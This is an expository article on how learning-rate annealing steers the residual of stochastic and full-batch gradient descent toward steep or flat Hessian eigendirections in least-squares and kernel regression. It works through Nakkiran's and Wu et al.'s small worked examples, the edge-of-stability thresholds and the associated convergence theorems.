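# How learning-rate schedules steer stochastic gradient descent along high-curvature directions

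## Learning rates, curvature and the direction of the remaining error

Gradient descent is the standard way to train neural networks and many simpler statistical models. At each step, it changes the model's parameters in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. The learning rate, or step size, controls the length of the steps. People usually start with a large learning rate and lower it later, often when the training error has stopped falling. The resulting model tends to do better on new data than one trained at the low rate throughout. Training nearly always stops with a little error left over, and one proposed explanation is that the schedule of learning rates affects whether that error lies along directions in which the training loss curves sharply or directions in which it is almost flat.

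Researchers have studied the link between learning rate and curvature for decades. *Automatic Learning Rate Maximization by On-Line Estimation of the Hessian's Eigenvectors* (LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter, 1992) proposed a way to choose the step size with little computation, by estimating the largest curvature of the loss during training. *Using Curvature Information for Fast Stochastic Search*, a 1996 conference paper, mentions the standard reason for lowering the rate late in training, which is that the steps are noisy and the parameters cannot settle until the noise dies down. The geometric explanation is newer, and it is easiest to follow in a model simple enough to solve by hand.

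### Least squares

Take n training examples, each a vector of inputs x_i with a numerical label y_i, and a linear model that predicts w·x_i, where w is the vector of parameters. Least squares looks for the w that minimises the training loss:

L(w) = (1/2n) Σ (w·x_i − y_i)²

The test loss is the same squared error averaged over the whole population the examples came from. Nobody can compute it exactly, but it is what matters once the model is in use.

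Full-batch gradient descent (GD) uses all n training examples at every step. It updates the parameters w to w − η∇L(w), where ∇L is the gradient of the training loss and η is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead uses the gradient on one example or a small batch, which takes far less computation but only approximates ∇L(w). Versions of SGD differ in how they pick the examples. Wu, Braverman and colleagues (2020), in *Direction Matters*, shuffle the training set at the start of each pass and go through it in batches. Luo, Huo and Mei (2022), in *The Directional Bias Helps Stochastic Gradient Descent to Generalize in Kernel Regression*, draw one example at random at each step. Annealing means lowering η during training, in steps or continuously.

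### One eigenvector at a time

The least-squares loss is shaped like a bowl. Its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is H = (1/n) Σ x_i x_iᵀ at every point. The eigenvectors of H are the axes of the bowl, and the eigenvalue h_i is the curvature along axis i. An axis is steep if its eigenvalue is large and flat if its eigenvalue is small. The data matrix is the same sum without the factor 1/n, so its eigenvalues γ_i satisfy h_i = γ_i/n.

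Let w* be the solution to which training converges, and let the residual be r = w − w*. The gradient at w is Hr, so one step of GD turns r into (I − ηH)r. In the coordinates of the eigenvectors this splits into separate one-dimensional problems:

r_i after t steps = (1 − ηh_i)^t × r_i at the start

The directions evolve independently, and how the residual changes in each one depends on the size and sign of the factor 1 − ηh_i. When ηh_i is below 1, the factor is positive and the residual shrinks smoothly. Between 1 and 2, the factor is negative but smaller than 1 in size, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands closer to it on the other side. Above 2, each overshoot lands farther away than the last, and the residual grows without limit. GD therefore converges from a general starting point only if η is below the stability threshold 2/h₁, where h₁ is the largest eigenvalue.

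Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* with a bowl whose Hessian eigenvalues are 20 and 1, so the threshold is 0.1. They run GD at a learning rate of 0.09, where it converges, and at 0.11, where it does not. The table shows the arithmetic for those two rates and two smaller ones.

| Learning rate | Factor per step, steep direction (20) | Factor per step, flat direction (1) | Steep residual after 20 steps | Flat residual after 20 steps |
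|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1.2% of start | 82% of start |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 36% of start |
| 0.09 | −0.80 | 0.91 | 1.2% of start | 15% of start |
| 0.11 | −1.20 | 0.89 | 38 times the start | 10% of start |

In the bottom row, GD diverges because the learning rate is too large for the steep direction. The error along the flat direction still shrinks faster than it does at the other three learning rates.

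The same threshold appears in neural networks, even though their losses are not quadratic. When Cohen and colleagues trained networks with full-batch GD, the largest Hessian eigenvalue typically rose to about 2/η and then hovered there. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) describes 2/η as a universal threshold for full-batch GD.

When the learning rate is small, the factor (1 − ηh_i)^t is close to exp(−ηh_i t), so the error decays fastest in steep directions and slowest in flat ones. In the first row of the table, if the two components start out equal, the flat one is about 71 times as large as the steep one after 20 steps. GD has fitted the steep direction first, so nearly all the remaining error lies in the flat one. In this field, "converging along" a direction means that the remaining error lies in that direction, so an algorithm that learns steep directions first converges along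 flat ones.

Beugnot, Mairal and Rudi (2022), in *On the Benefits of Large Learning Rates for Kernel Methods*, show that under GD the flattest direction decays slowest exactly when η is below 2/(h₁ + h_n), where h_n is the smallest eigenvalue. In the example, this threshold is 2/21, or about 0.095. GD converges with the steep direction decaying slowest only when η is between about 0.095 and 0.1.

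### What changes with SGD

SGD follows the same rule with noise on top. In the form that *A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) uses, the residual along eigenvector i becomes (1 − ηh_i)r_i plus η times the noise in that direction. Squaring and averaging over the noise gives

E[r_i²] at the next step = (1 − ηh_i)² E[r_i²] + η² × (mean squared noise along i)

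When the learning rate η is small, each step shrinks the residual by an amount proportional to η and adds noise proportional to η². The noise becomes negligible, so SGD behaves much like GD and fits flat directions last. *Complex Stochastic Gradient Descent and Directional Bias in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for SGD with a small learning rate when the model can fit the data exactly.

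At larger learning rates, SGD stops resembling GD, because the loss on a single example can have far more curvature than the average loss over all examples. The loss on example i curves only along x_i, with curvature d_i, the squared length of x_i. If the n examples are all orthogonal, the curvature of the training loss along x_i is only d_i/n. A learning rate can therefore be well within the stable range for GD and still make SGD overshoot badly whenever it samples one of the examples with the largest d_i. Papers in this area call such rates "moderate", although they are large for SGD.

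### When the direction matters

The Rayleigh quotient, rᵀHr / rᵀr, summarises the direction of a residual r in a single number, the curvature along r. It is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by the squared components of r, so it ranges from h_n when r lies along the flattest eigenvector to h₁ when r lies along the top one. With eigenvalues 20 and 1 and equal starting components, the quotient falls from 10.5 to about 1.004 after 20 steps of GD at a rate of 0.01.

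Whether the direction of the remaining error matters depends on when training stops. In a least-squares problem with one solution, every convergent schedule reaches the same w*, where the remaining error is zero and has no direction. Nakkiran (2020), in *Learning Rate Annealing Can Provably Help Generalization, Even for Convex Problems*, observed that early stopping breaks this uniqueness. Early stopping means ending training before convergence, either at a chosen positive training loss or after a chosen number of steps. The parameter values with the same training loss form a level set, and the schedule influences which point in that set training reaches.

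For a quadratic loss, each level set is an ellipsoid around the minimum w*, narrow in steep directions and long in flat ones. The level set at a loss α above the minimum crosses axis i at a distance √(2α/h_i) from w*, where h_i is the Hessian eigenvalue for that axis. With eigenvalues 20 and 1, the crossing on the flat axis is about 4.5 times as far from w* as the crossing on the steep axis, though the training loss is the same at both.

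Points on one level set of the training loss can have different test losses because the test loss is a bowl of a different shape. Three or thirty examples never reproduce the population's curvature exactly. If the training and test bowls had the same shape and centre, every point on the level set would have the same test loss, and the direction of the residual would not matter, with or without early stopping. If the bowls share a centre but differ in shape, the gap in test loss between the best and worst points of a level set is proportional to α, so reducing the training loss by a factor of a thousand reduces the gap by the same factor.

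In practice, training nearly always stops early in this sense. Wu and colleagues consider reaching the exact minimum usually intractable and unnecessary. Nakkiran adds that neural networks cannot reach it under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

### Kernel regression

Much of the theory concerns kernel regression, which keeps the linear algebra of least squares but can fit curved functions. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice, which *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) uses as its first example, is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/s²). It equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and the bandwidth s sets the distance over which it falls.

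The Gram matrix K contains the kernel value k(x_i, x_j) for every pair of training inputs. A kernel k must be symmetric, and every Gram matrix it produces must have no negative eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of K are γ₁ ≥ ... ≥ γ_n, and its diagonal entries, sorted from largest to smallest, are d₁ ≥ ... ≥ d_n. When the bandwidth is very small, the kernel treats all the training inputs as unlike one another, and K approaches the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all equal. Increasing the bandwidth makes the inputs look more alike, until one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest.

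The fitted function is a weighted sum of kernel functions, one for each training input:

f(x) = α₁k(x₁, x) + ... + α_n k(x_n, x)

With the kernel above, this places a bump at every training input, and training sets the heights α_i, which can be positive or negative. Ordinary linear regression is the special case k(x, x′) = x·x′. The Gram matrix of this kernel has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the data matrix, so γ denotes both.

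Each kernel generates a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space or RKHS, which consists of all such weighted sums (over any inputs, not only the training ones) and their limits. The RKHS norm measures the size of a function in this space. For common kernels it is small for smooth functions and large for jagged ones. For the weighted sum above, the squared norm is αᵀKα, where α is the vector of weights. The same quantity in terms of the function's values at the training inputs is

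‖f‖² = Σ (component of those values along eigenvector i of K)² / γ_i

Dividing by γ_i penalises components with small eigenvalues more, so a component with eigenvalue 0.01 adds a hundred times as much as an equally large one with eigenvalue 1.

Infinitely many functions pass through a finite set of points, so kernel regression requires a rule for choosing among them, usually to take the one with the smallest RKHS norm. This function is always a weighted sum of the kernel functions k(x_i, ·) at the n training inputs. Any candidate can be split into such a sum plus a part orthogonal to all n kernel functions. In an RKHS, a function's value at x_i equals its inner product with k(x_i, ·), so the orthogonal part is zero at every training input. Removing any nonzero orthogonal part therefore lowers the norm without changing the fit. If the kernel matrix K is invertible, the weights must be K⁻¹y,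 where y is the vector of labels.

Learning rates from different papers need conversion before they can be compared, because the papers use different gradients and loss scalings. Luo and colleagues run gradient descent on the weights α, where the training loss is ‖y − Kα‖²/2n and the Hessian is K²/n, with eigenvalues γ_i²/n. Beugnot and colleagues take the gradient in the function space itself, where the eigenvalues are γ_i/n. The eigenvectors of K have the same order of curvature in both versions, but the stability thresholds differ, and a ratio of 100 between the largest and smallest curvature in function space becomes 10,000 in the weights. Wu and colleagues omit the factor ½ from the loss, which doubles every Hessian eigenvalue and halves every threshold.

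### The same destination by different routes

In all these models, SGD and GD converge to the same solution, provided their learning rates let them converge. For kernel regression with an invertible K, only one set of weights fits the data. Linear regression with more parameters than examples has infinitely many perfect fits, but the gradient on example i is a multiple of x_i, so both algorithms move only within the span of the training inputs. The only perfect fit they can reach is the one closest to the starting point. When training starts from zero, as it usually does, this is the perfect fit with the smallest norm.

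The textbook reason for annealing, which is to reduce the noise in SGD, also doesn't apply here. At a perfect fit the gradient on every example is zero, so the noise fades by itself as the loss falls, provided the learning rate is small enough for every example. If annealing improves the test loss in such a model, it must do so in some other way.

The claim is that if SGD runs at a moderate learning rate long enough to fit the flat directions while the steepest ones keep oscillating, then continues at a lower rate and stops at a small positive training loss, the residual will lie mostly along the top eigenvectors of the Hessian. If the same loss were reached by SGD at a small rate throughout, or by GD at a small or moderate rate, the residual would lie mostly along the flattest eigenvectors, and the parameters would be farther from the solution, often with a higher test loss. Nakkiran described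 the underlying mechanism in 2020 for GD on a two-parameter linear regression. Later that year, Wu and colleagues formulated the contrast between SGD and GD for linear regression with many more parameters than examples. In 2022, Luo and colleagues extended it to kernel regression, and Beugnot and colleagues examined a version for kernel methods that uses plain GD and a single fixed learning rate.

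## Two-dimensional examples solved exactly

A large initial learning rate can improve generalisation even in a model with two parameters, where a handful of multiplications gives the exact answer. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, had already proved that it can do so in a simplified neural network. In their network, updates at the high rate are too noisy to fit one of two kinds of pattern, which the network learns only after the rate is lowered. Their argument depends on the loss being non-convex, meaning that it is not shaped like a single bowl. Nakkiran showed that the effect can also occur when the loss is convex.

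### Three samples on two axes

In Nakkiran's example, each input x is one of two perpendicular unit vectors, e₁ or e₂, with equal probability. The label is w*·x, with no noise. Let u and v be the components of the residual w − w* along e₁ and e₂. The squared error is u² on an input e₁ and v² on an input e₂, so the test loss is (u² + v²)/2.

Now draw three training samples. Six of the eight equally likely sequences contain both vectors, so with probability 3/4 one vector appears twice and the other once. Call the repeated one e₁. The training loss is then

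L(u, v) = (2/3)u² + (1/3)v²

Both losses are zero at w*, but the training loss is twice as steep along u as along v, while the test loss is equally steep in every direction. Suppose training stops at a training loss of ε. If all the remaining error lies along u, then u² = 1.5ε and the test loss is 0.75ε. If it all lies along v, then v² = 3ε and the test loss is 1.5ε. At every other point on the level set, the test loss is between these two values.

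Nakkiran models a small learning rate as gradient flow, the limit of GD as the step size goes to zero. Under this flow, u shrinks as exp(−4t/3) and v as exp(−2t/3), so by the time v has fallen to a tenth of its starting value, u has fallen to a hundredth. Starting from u = v = 1 and stopping at ε = 0.01, gradient flow ends at about u = 0.028 and v = 0.168, where the test loss is 0.0146, or 1.46ε. Stopping at ε = 0.001 gives a test loss of 1.496ε, and the multiple approaches 1.5 as ε shrinks.

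GD with learning rate η multiplies u by 1 − 4η/3 and v by 1 − 2η/3 at each step. (The loss has no factor ½, so the Hessian eigenvalues are 4/3 and 2/3.) Nakkiran's large rate, η = 1.5, is exactly the stability threshold and makes the multipliers −1 and 0. The steep coordinate flips sign at every step without changing size, and the flat one reaches its solution in a single step. From u = v = 1, the training loss drops from 1 to 2/3 on the first step and stays there.

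Switching to gradient flow at any later point shrinks u and leaves v at zero. When the training loss reaches ε, the test loss is exactly 0.75ε. At ε = 0.01 that is 0.0075, about half the test loss from gradient flow alone.

With the remaining probability of 1/4, all three samples are the same vector. The training loss then depends on only one parameter, and the other stays at its starting value of zero. Both schedules end with the same test loss. (At η = 1.5 the moving coordinate doubles in size at every step, but gradient flow afterwards brings it back to the same distance from the solution.) To make his bound hold for every ε below 1, Nakkiran sets both components of w* above 100, so the parameter that stays at zero adds at least 5,000 to the test loss, while annealing in the other case saves less than 0.75. The benefit would be too small to notice in an average over all training sets,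 and the result concerns only the three in four where the samples are not all the same.

### The ratio of test to training curvature

In an appendix, Nakkiran extends the example to any number of parameters, assuming that the training and test losses have the same eigenvectors. The training loss is then Σ a_i r_i² and the test loss is Σ b_i r_i², where r_i is the residual along eigenvector i. A residual along eigenvector i with training loss ε has test loss ε·b_i/a_i. Among all points with training loss ε, the test loss therefore ranges from ε times the smallest ratio b_i/a_i to ε times the largest. In the three-sample example, the ratios are 0.75 and 1.5.

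The large rate is now η = 1/a₁, which again makes the steepest coordinate flip sign at constant size while all the less steep ones shrink. Nakkiran's lemma compares two procedures that both stop at training loss ε:

- K steps of GD at the large rate, followed by gradient flow, give a test loss of at most ε·b₁/a₁ plus a term that shrinks exponentially in K (when the top eigenvalue is unique).
- Gradient flow alone gives a test loss of at least (1 − δ)ε times the smallest ratio within a block of flat directions, where δ is a small number.

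The lemma has two conditions on the starting point. The steepest direction must contribute more than ε to the initial training loss, since otherwise training could stop before the second stage. The gap between the flat block and the steeper directions must also be wide enough for gradient flow to almost eliminate the steeper ones before it stops.

Annealing thus selects the ratio for the steepest direction, and the lemma doesn't guarantee that this ratio is low. A small change to the example reverses the result. Suppose e₁ appears with probability 0.9 and e₂ with probability 0.1, and the three samples again contain two of e₁ and one of e₂. The training loss is the same as before, but the test loss is 0.9u² + 0.1v², and the ratios become 1.35 and 0.3. Annealed GD now stops at 1.35ε and gradient flow close to 0.3ε, so annealing makes the test loss about 4.5 times as high. Annealing helped in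 the original example because the training set overrepresented the steep direction, but here the training set underrepresents it.

The assumption that the training and test Hessians share eigenvectors is also strong. It holds here because every input lies on one of two fixed axes, but for an ordinary random sample the two Hessians have different eigenvectors.

### Two points, with GD and SGD side by side

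Nakkiran's GD runs right at the edge of divergence. Wu and colleagues built a similar example in which GD converges comfortably and SGD, at the same learning rate, does not. It has two training inputs, (2, 0) and (0, 1), both with label 0, so the solution is w* = (0, 0) and the parameters (u, v) are themselves the residual. The loss on the first example is 4u² and on the second v². Their average is

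L(u, v) = (4u² + v²)/2

with curvature 4 along u and 1 along v. Taken separately, the two examples have curvatures of 8 and 2. The stability threshold is therefore 0.5 for the average loss but only 0.25 for the first example. Wu and colleagues start at (0.6, 0.6) with a learning rate of 0.275, which lies between the two, and later lower it to 0.025.

At a learning rate of η = 0.275, each step of GD multiplies u by 1 − 4η = −0.1 and v by 1 − η = 0.725. SGD takes two steps per epoch (one pass through the training set). The step on the first example multiplies u by 1 − 8η = −1.2 and leaves v unchanged, and the step on the second multiplies v by 1 − 2η = 0.45 and leaves u unchanged. SGD shuffles the examples, but their order doesn't affect its position at the end of an epoch.

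| Schedule | Size of u (steep) | Size of v (flat) | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| GD, 10 steps at 0.275 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.024 | 0.0003 |
| SGD, 10 epochs at 0.275 | 3.7 | 0.0002 | 27.6 |
| SGD, 10 epochs at 0.275, then 23 at 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.00006 | 0.00096 |
| SGD, 51 epochs at 0.025 | 0.000007 | 0.044 | 0.00096 |

After ten epochs, SGD has nearly solved the flat coordinate, even though its training loss has risen about thirtyfold and is tens of thousands of times higher than GD's. Lowering the learning rate then removes most of the error in the steep coordinate. Wu and colleagues describe the two phases as fitting the flat losses first and the sharp losses afterwards.

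The last two rows have the same training loss, but the annealed run ends half as far from the solution as the run at the small rate, and it took 33 epochs instead of 51. If the test loss is proportional to the squared distance from the solution, as in the linear-regression model that Wu and colleagues later study, the annealed run's test loss is a quarter of the other run's.

### Why the average is smoother than its parts

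In any direction, the curvature of the average loss is the average of the individual losses' curvatures. Along u, the first example has curvature 8 and the second has curvature 0, so every GD step uses a loss with curvature 4, while SGD steps alternate between losses with curvature 8 and 0. The step with curvature 0 does not correct the overshoot from the step with curvature 8.

A lemma in the *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) shows that if the curvature of example i's loss is at most L_i, the curvature of the average loss is at most the mean of the L_i. In the two-point example, that mean is 5, but the maximum curvature is only 4 because the two examples' losses curve in different directions. It would be 5 if the inputs were parallel.

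For perpendicular inputs, one epoch of SGD at rate η, taking one example at a time, has exactly the same effect as one step of GD at rate nη, where n is the number of examples. GD at rate 0.55 would therefore go through the same points as SGD in the table, and it would diverge if the rate were never lowered, since 0.55 is above GD's threshold of 0.5. So GD can produce the same bias, but only at a rate n times as large.

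Wu and colleagues therefore object that Nakkiran's large learning rate grows in proportion to the size of the training set, which makes it unusable in practice. The objection is sound in their own setting, where the inputs are nearly perpendicular, but it applies less well to his two-parameter example. With many samples spread over only two axes, a₁ approaches ½ and the large rate 1/a₁ settles near 2. But by then the training bowl is almost as round as the test bowl, so annealing no longer helps.

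The gap between individual and average curvature also appears in neural networks. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) measured Batch Sharpness, the curvature of each mini-batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches. When they trained networks on the CIFAR-10 image dataset with SGD, Batch Sharpness typically rose to about 2/η and hovered there. The largest eigenvalue of the full-batch Hessian levelled off at a lower value, and smaller batches lowered it further. In the two-point example, Batch Sharpness is 7.6 at the starting point, just above 2/η = 7.3, even though the full-batch curvature never exceeds 4.

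The comparison is limited because the curvature is fixed in linear regression, while the curvature of a network's loss changes during training. In linear regression, the oscillation grows until someone lowers the learning rate. Andreyev and Beneventano found that when SGD overshoots in a network, Batch Sharpness spikes and then falls rapidly, so the instability can end without a change in the learning rate.

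### How long the bias lasts

Wu and colleagues use their example to show the direction in which SGD approaches the solution after annealing. The result is less clear-cut when the second stage runs longer. The calculation below uses their formulas but is not in their paper.

At a rate of 0.025, each epoch of SGD multiplies the steep coordinate u by 0.8 and the flat coordinate v by 0.95. When the second stage begins, u is about 18,000 times as large as v, but the ratio falls by about 16% per epoch. After 57 epochs the two coordinates are equal, at about 0.00001 each, and after 100 epochs v is 1,600 times as large as u. SGD ends up approaching the solution along the flat direction, as it would have if it had used the small rate from the beginning.

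At this small rate the bias is temporary, so whether it remains at the end depends on when training stops. Each first-stage epoch at 0.275 makes the bias last about 5.7 epochs longer at 0.025 and lowers the training loss at which the coordinates become equal by a factor of about nine.

| Epochs at 0.275 | Epochs at 0.025 until u and v are equal | Training loss at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.1 |
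| 3 | 17 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 29 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 57 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

After ten epochs at the high rate, the bias persists down to any training loss that would matter in practice. After three epochs at the high rate, training to a loss of 0.001 leaves the error split about evenly between the two directions. Some benefit remains even then, because with an even split the squared distance from the solution is 40% of what it would be at the same training loss if the residual lay wholly along v.

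Nakkiran's example seems to escape this only because its steep curvature is exactly twice the flat one. That makes the multiplier for v zero, so v is exactly zero after one step and stays there. With five samples, three on one axis and two on the other, the large rate 1/a₁ gives multipliers of −1 and −1/3. After K steps from (1, 1), v has size 3⁻ᴷ, and under gradient flow the two coordinates become equal in size when both reach 27⁻ᴷ. This is why the general lemma has a leftover term that depends on K and not on ε. For any fixed K, a low enough stopping loss makes that term larger than the gain.

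The general theorems have the same limit. Wu and colleagues prove that SGD lies along the top eigenvector at some suitable stopping time, but not that it does so at every later time. Luo and colleagues prove the same for kernel regression.

A second-stage rate between 0.2 and 0.25 would make the bias permanent, because the steep coordinate would shrink more slowly than the flat one. The lower limit is the threshold that Beugnot and colleagues derived for GD, 2/(h₁ + h_n), with the single-example curvatures 8 and 2 in place of the Hessian eigenvalues. At 0.225, for instance, the multipliers are −0.8 and 0.55. Lowering the rate from 0.275 to 0.225 therefore reduces the steep error exactly as fast as lowering it to 0.025, but the flat error falls faster still, so the bias gets stronger with every epoch. Choosing a rate in this range requires knowing the curvatures well, and the range narrows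 as the ratio between them grows. If the steepest example had a hundred times the curvature of the flattest, the range would cover only the top 1% of the stable rates.

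## Theorems on how SGD converges in linear and kernel regression

In the two-point example the inputs are exactly perpendicular, so a step on one example doesn't change the error on the other. Real inputs overlap, but Wu and colleagues proved that SGD with a moderate learning rate still ends up along the top eigenvector if the overlaps are small enough. Luo and colleagues adapted the proof to kernel regression.

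### Linear regression in very high dimension

Wu and colleagues build each input x from a random direction in a p-dimensional space and an independent random length of at most 1. Each label is w*·x, without noise, and p is far larger than the number of examples n. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. In 10,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 0.01.

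We number the examples so that their squared lengths satisfy d₁ ≥ ... ≥ d_n. If the inputs were exactly perpendicular, these squared lengths would be the eigenvalues of the data matrix, and the inputs would point along its eigenvectors. When the inputs overlap slightly, each eigenvalue γ_i is still close to d_i. If d₁ is also clearly larger than d₂, the steepest direction of the training loss is almost the direction of the longest input.

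With batch size b and no factor of ½ in the loss, a step on a batch that contains example i multiplies the error along x_i by about 1 − 2ηd_i/b. When η exceeds b/d_i, this factor falls below −1 and the error grows, so the longest example is the first to become unstable as the learning rate rises.

Apart from small corrections for the overlaps, the three theorems are:

- SGD with a moderate rate has a first stage with η between b/d₁ and b/d₂ and a second stage with η below b/(2d₁). For suitable lengths of the two stages, the Rayleigh quotient of the residual is at least (1 − ε)γ₁.
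- GD with any rates below n/(2d₁) reaches a Rayleigh quotient of at most (1 + ε)γ_n after enough steps.
- SGD with a constant rate below b/(2d₁) reaches the same low quotient as GD.

The Rayleigh quotient here uses the data matrix, so γ₁ is its maximum and γ_n its minimum. Each statement holds for a small ε, with high probability over the random training set. In the two results about SGD, the overlaps limit how small ε can be. The starting point must have some error on every example, which a random start guarantees.

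In the first-stage window, the error on the longest example grows while the errors on all the others shrink. The second-stage limit, b/(2d₁), is the learning rate at which the longest example's factor reaches zero, so no example overshoots below it. The limit for GD is the corresponding learning rate for the average loss, which is half of GD's stability threshold. If a batch contains less than about half the training set, the first-stage window overlaps the range for GD, and the theorems give opposite results for SGD and GD at the same learning rate.

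The window also moves in proportion to the batch size. Wu and colleagues think this partly explains the linear scaling rule, the common practice of raising the initial learning rate in proportion to the batch size.

### How wide the window is

The window can be very narrow. Suppose the batch size is 1 and there are 100 nearly perpendicular examples with lengths spread uniformly between 0.5 and 1. The two largest squared lengths are then about 0.990 and 0.980 on average, so the window runs from 1.010 to 1.020. In the middle of the window, the error on the longest example grows by about 1% per epoch, while the error on the second longest shrinks by about 1% and takes roughly 450 epochs to fall to a hundredth of its starting size.

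A remark in the paper relaxes this restriction. If η lies between b/d_r and b/d_{r+1}, the r longest examples are unstable together, and the residual ends up in the space spanned by the top r eigenvectors. Wu and colleagues do not write out a proof of this extension, but it applies to their own simulation, where a rate of 1.05 makes about five of the 100 examples unstable. All five have squared lengths above 0.95, so the Rayleigh quotient is close to its maximum however the residual divides among them. The residual's component along the longest example also grows fastest, by 7.9% per epoch against 5.9% for the second longest, so its size relative to the second increases about sevenfold in 100 epochs.

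The results for GD and small-rate SGD depend on a similar gap at the other end of the spectrum, between the two smallest squared lengths, which are about 0.255 and 0.260 in the example. At a rate of 0.2, SGD needs about 1,000 epochs to increase the ratio of the error along the flattest direction to the error along the next flattest tenfold, and by then both errors are around 10⁻⁴⁸ of their starting size. At any realistic stopping point, the residual is therefore spread over several flat directions. The Rayleigh quotient gets close to its minimum much sooner. If the errors start out equal, it is within about 5% of the minimum after 100 epochs.

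### Why the kernel rates contain squares

Luo and colleagues study SGD on the weights α of a kernel regression. They assume that the Gram matrix K is diagonally dominant, meaning that every off-diagonal entry has absolute value at most τ, where τ is much smaller than the smallest diagonal entry d_n. Two different training inputs are then almost unrelated under the kernel. They report that such matrices occur in text data with string kernels, image retrieval and bioinformatics, but note that diagonal dominance is undesirable in classification and clustering because it leaves too little information about which points belong together.

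The prediction on example i is K_i·α, where K_i is the i-th row of K. Training the weights is therefore linear regression with the rows of K as inputs. One step of SGD on example i is

α ← α − η(K_i·α − y_i)K_i

If K is exactly diagonal, the only non-zero entry in row K_i is d_i. Changing the weight α_i by 1 changes the prediction for example i by d_i, and the gradient with respect to α_i is the prediction error times d_i. So each step on example i multiplies the error in α_i by 1 − ηd_i². If the off-diagonal entries are small, the squared length of K_i is still about d_i².

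If the gradient is taken in function space instead, the factor is 1 − ηd_i, with d_i no longer squared. For diagonal entries of 2 and 1, the first-stage window for η runs from 0.5 to 2 in weight space and from 1 to 2 in function space.

| | Linear regression | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Shuffled batches of b | One example at random |
| Loss on example i | (w·x_i − y_i)² | ½(K_i·α − y_i)² |
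| Curvature of that loss | 2d_i | About d_i² |
| First-stage rate | Between b/d₁ and b/d₂ | Between 2/d₁² and 2/d₂² |
| Second-stage rate | Below b/(2d₁) | Below 1/d₁² |
| Rate for GD | Below n/(2d₁) | Below n/d₁² |

With a batch size of 1, the two columns follow the same rule. The first-stage learning rate lies between 2 divided by the largest single-example curvature and 2 divided by the second largest, and the second-stage rate is at most half the lower limit.

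The conclusions also match, though the kernel version measures direction by ‖Kr‖/‖r‖, the square root of the Rayleigh quotient for K², where r is the residual in the weights. After two-stage SGD, E‖Kr‖/E‖r‖ is at least (1 − 2ε)γ₁, while GD brings ‖Kr‖/‖r‖ down to almost γ_n. For GD, Luo and colleagues use diagonal dominance only to keep the learning rate in the stable range. They point out that any ε with (1 − 2ε)γ₁ > γ_n is enough to separate the two algorithms, so ε need not be tiny for that purpose. They have no theorem for SGD at a small learning rate.

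The kernel theorem for SGD compares two averages over runs, so it does not show that the residual in a typical run lies along the top eigenvector. SGD here draws examples independently, and some runs draw a given example much less often than others. Suppose K is exactly diagonal, there are ten examples, and the second-stage rate is 0.9/d₁². Each draw of the first example then cuts the steep error to a tenth. After 100 steps, the average steep error is 8 × 10⁻⁵ of its size at the start of the stage, but in a run that draws the first example the expected ten times, the fraction is 10⁻¹⁰. A few runs that rarely draw the first example can therefore dominate both averages. The linear-regression theorem does not have this problem because it uses SGD with shuffling, which uses every example exactly once per epoch.

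### The proof

If K is exactly diagonal, the errors evolve separately and the argument is the same as in the two-point example. The conference version of Luo and colleagues' paper sketches the proof for this case.

When examples overlap, their errors no longer evolve separately, and different shuffles give different results because the steps do not commute. No single matrix describes every epoch, so the eigenvector calculation used for GD does not apply. Wu and colleagues instead split the residual into two parts and bound how much each can change in one epoch, whatever the order of the examples.

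The first part, of size S, is the component of the residual along the one direction in the span of the data that is perpendicular to x₂, ..., x_n. The gradients of the other examples are perpendicular to this direction, so only steps on the first example can change this part directly. The second part, of size F, is the projection of the residual onto the span of x₂, ..., x_n. In the kernel proof, the rows of K replace the inputs.

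From one epoch to the next, the two sizes satisfy

S_{k+1} ≥ q_S S_k − ξF_k

F_{k+1} ≤ q_F F_k + ξS_k

together with a matching upper bound on S. The factor q_S is about |1 − 2ηd₁/b|. The factor q_F is about the largest of |1 − 2ηd_i/b| over the other examples. The leakage ξ is 4η√n·ι/b, where ι is an upper bound on the cosine between any two inputs. It is zero for perpendicular inputs, and the two parts then evolve independently.

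In the first-stage window, q_S is above 1 and q_F is below 1, so S grows while F shrinks. But as S grows, it adds more error to F. The table illustrates this with made-up values (q_S = 1.2, q_F = 0.8 and ξ = 0.001), starting from S = F = 1 and treating the upper bounds as equalities.

| Epochs | S | F left from the start | F leaked from S | Total F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 0.005 | 0.33 |
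| 10 | 6.2 | 0.11 | 0.015 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 15 | 0.035 | 0.038 | 0.074 |
| 20 | 38 | 0.012 | 0.096 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 240 | 0.001 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

F reaches its lowest value after 15 epochs and then rises along with S. The ratio of F to S keeps improving, but the second stage has to bring S down from its peak, and the leaked error in the flat directions may shrink much more slowly. A longer first stage always strengthens the bias when the inputs are perpendicular, but when they overlap, the guarantee holds only if the leakage is small compared with the growth of S over the whole stage. The theorems therefore require the overlaps to be smaller than some power of ε. Bringing the residual closer to the top eigenvector takes a longer first stage, during which S grows exponentially.

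In both proofs, the first stage lasts log(1/ε) epochs or steps, up to a constant. By its end, F is below εβ, where β is a target size, and S has stayed above β. In the second stage, q_S is also below 1, and S shrinks by at least a constant factor per epoch while it exceeds β. F stays below εβ, though the proof does not show that it keeps shrinking. Stopping when S is around β therefore leaves F at most about ε times S.

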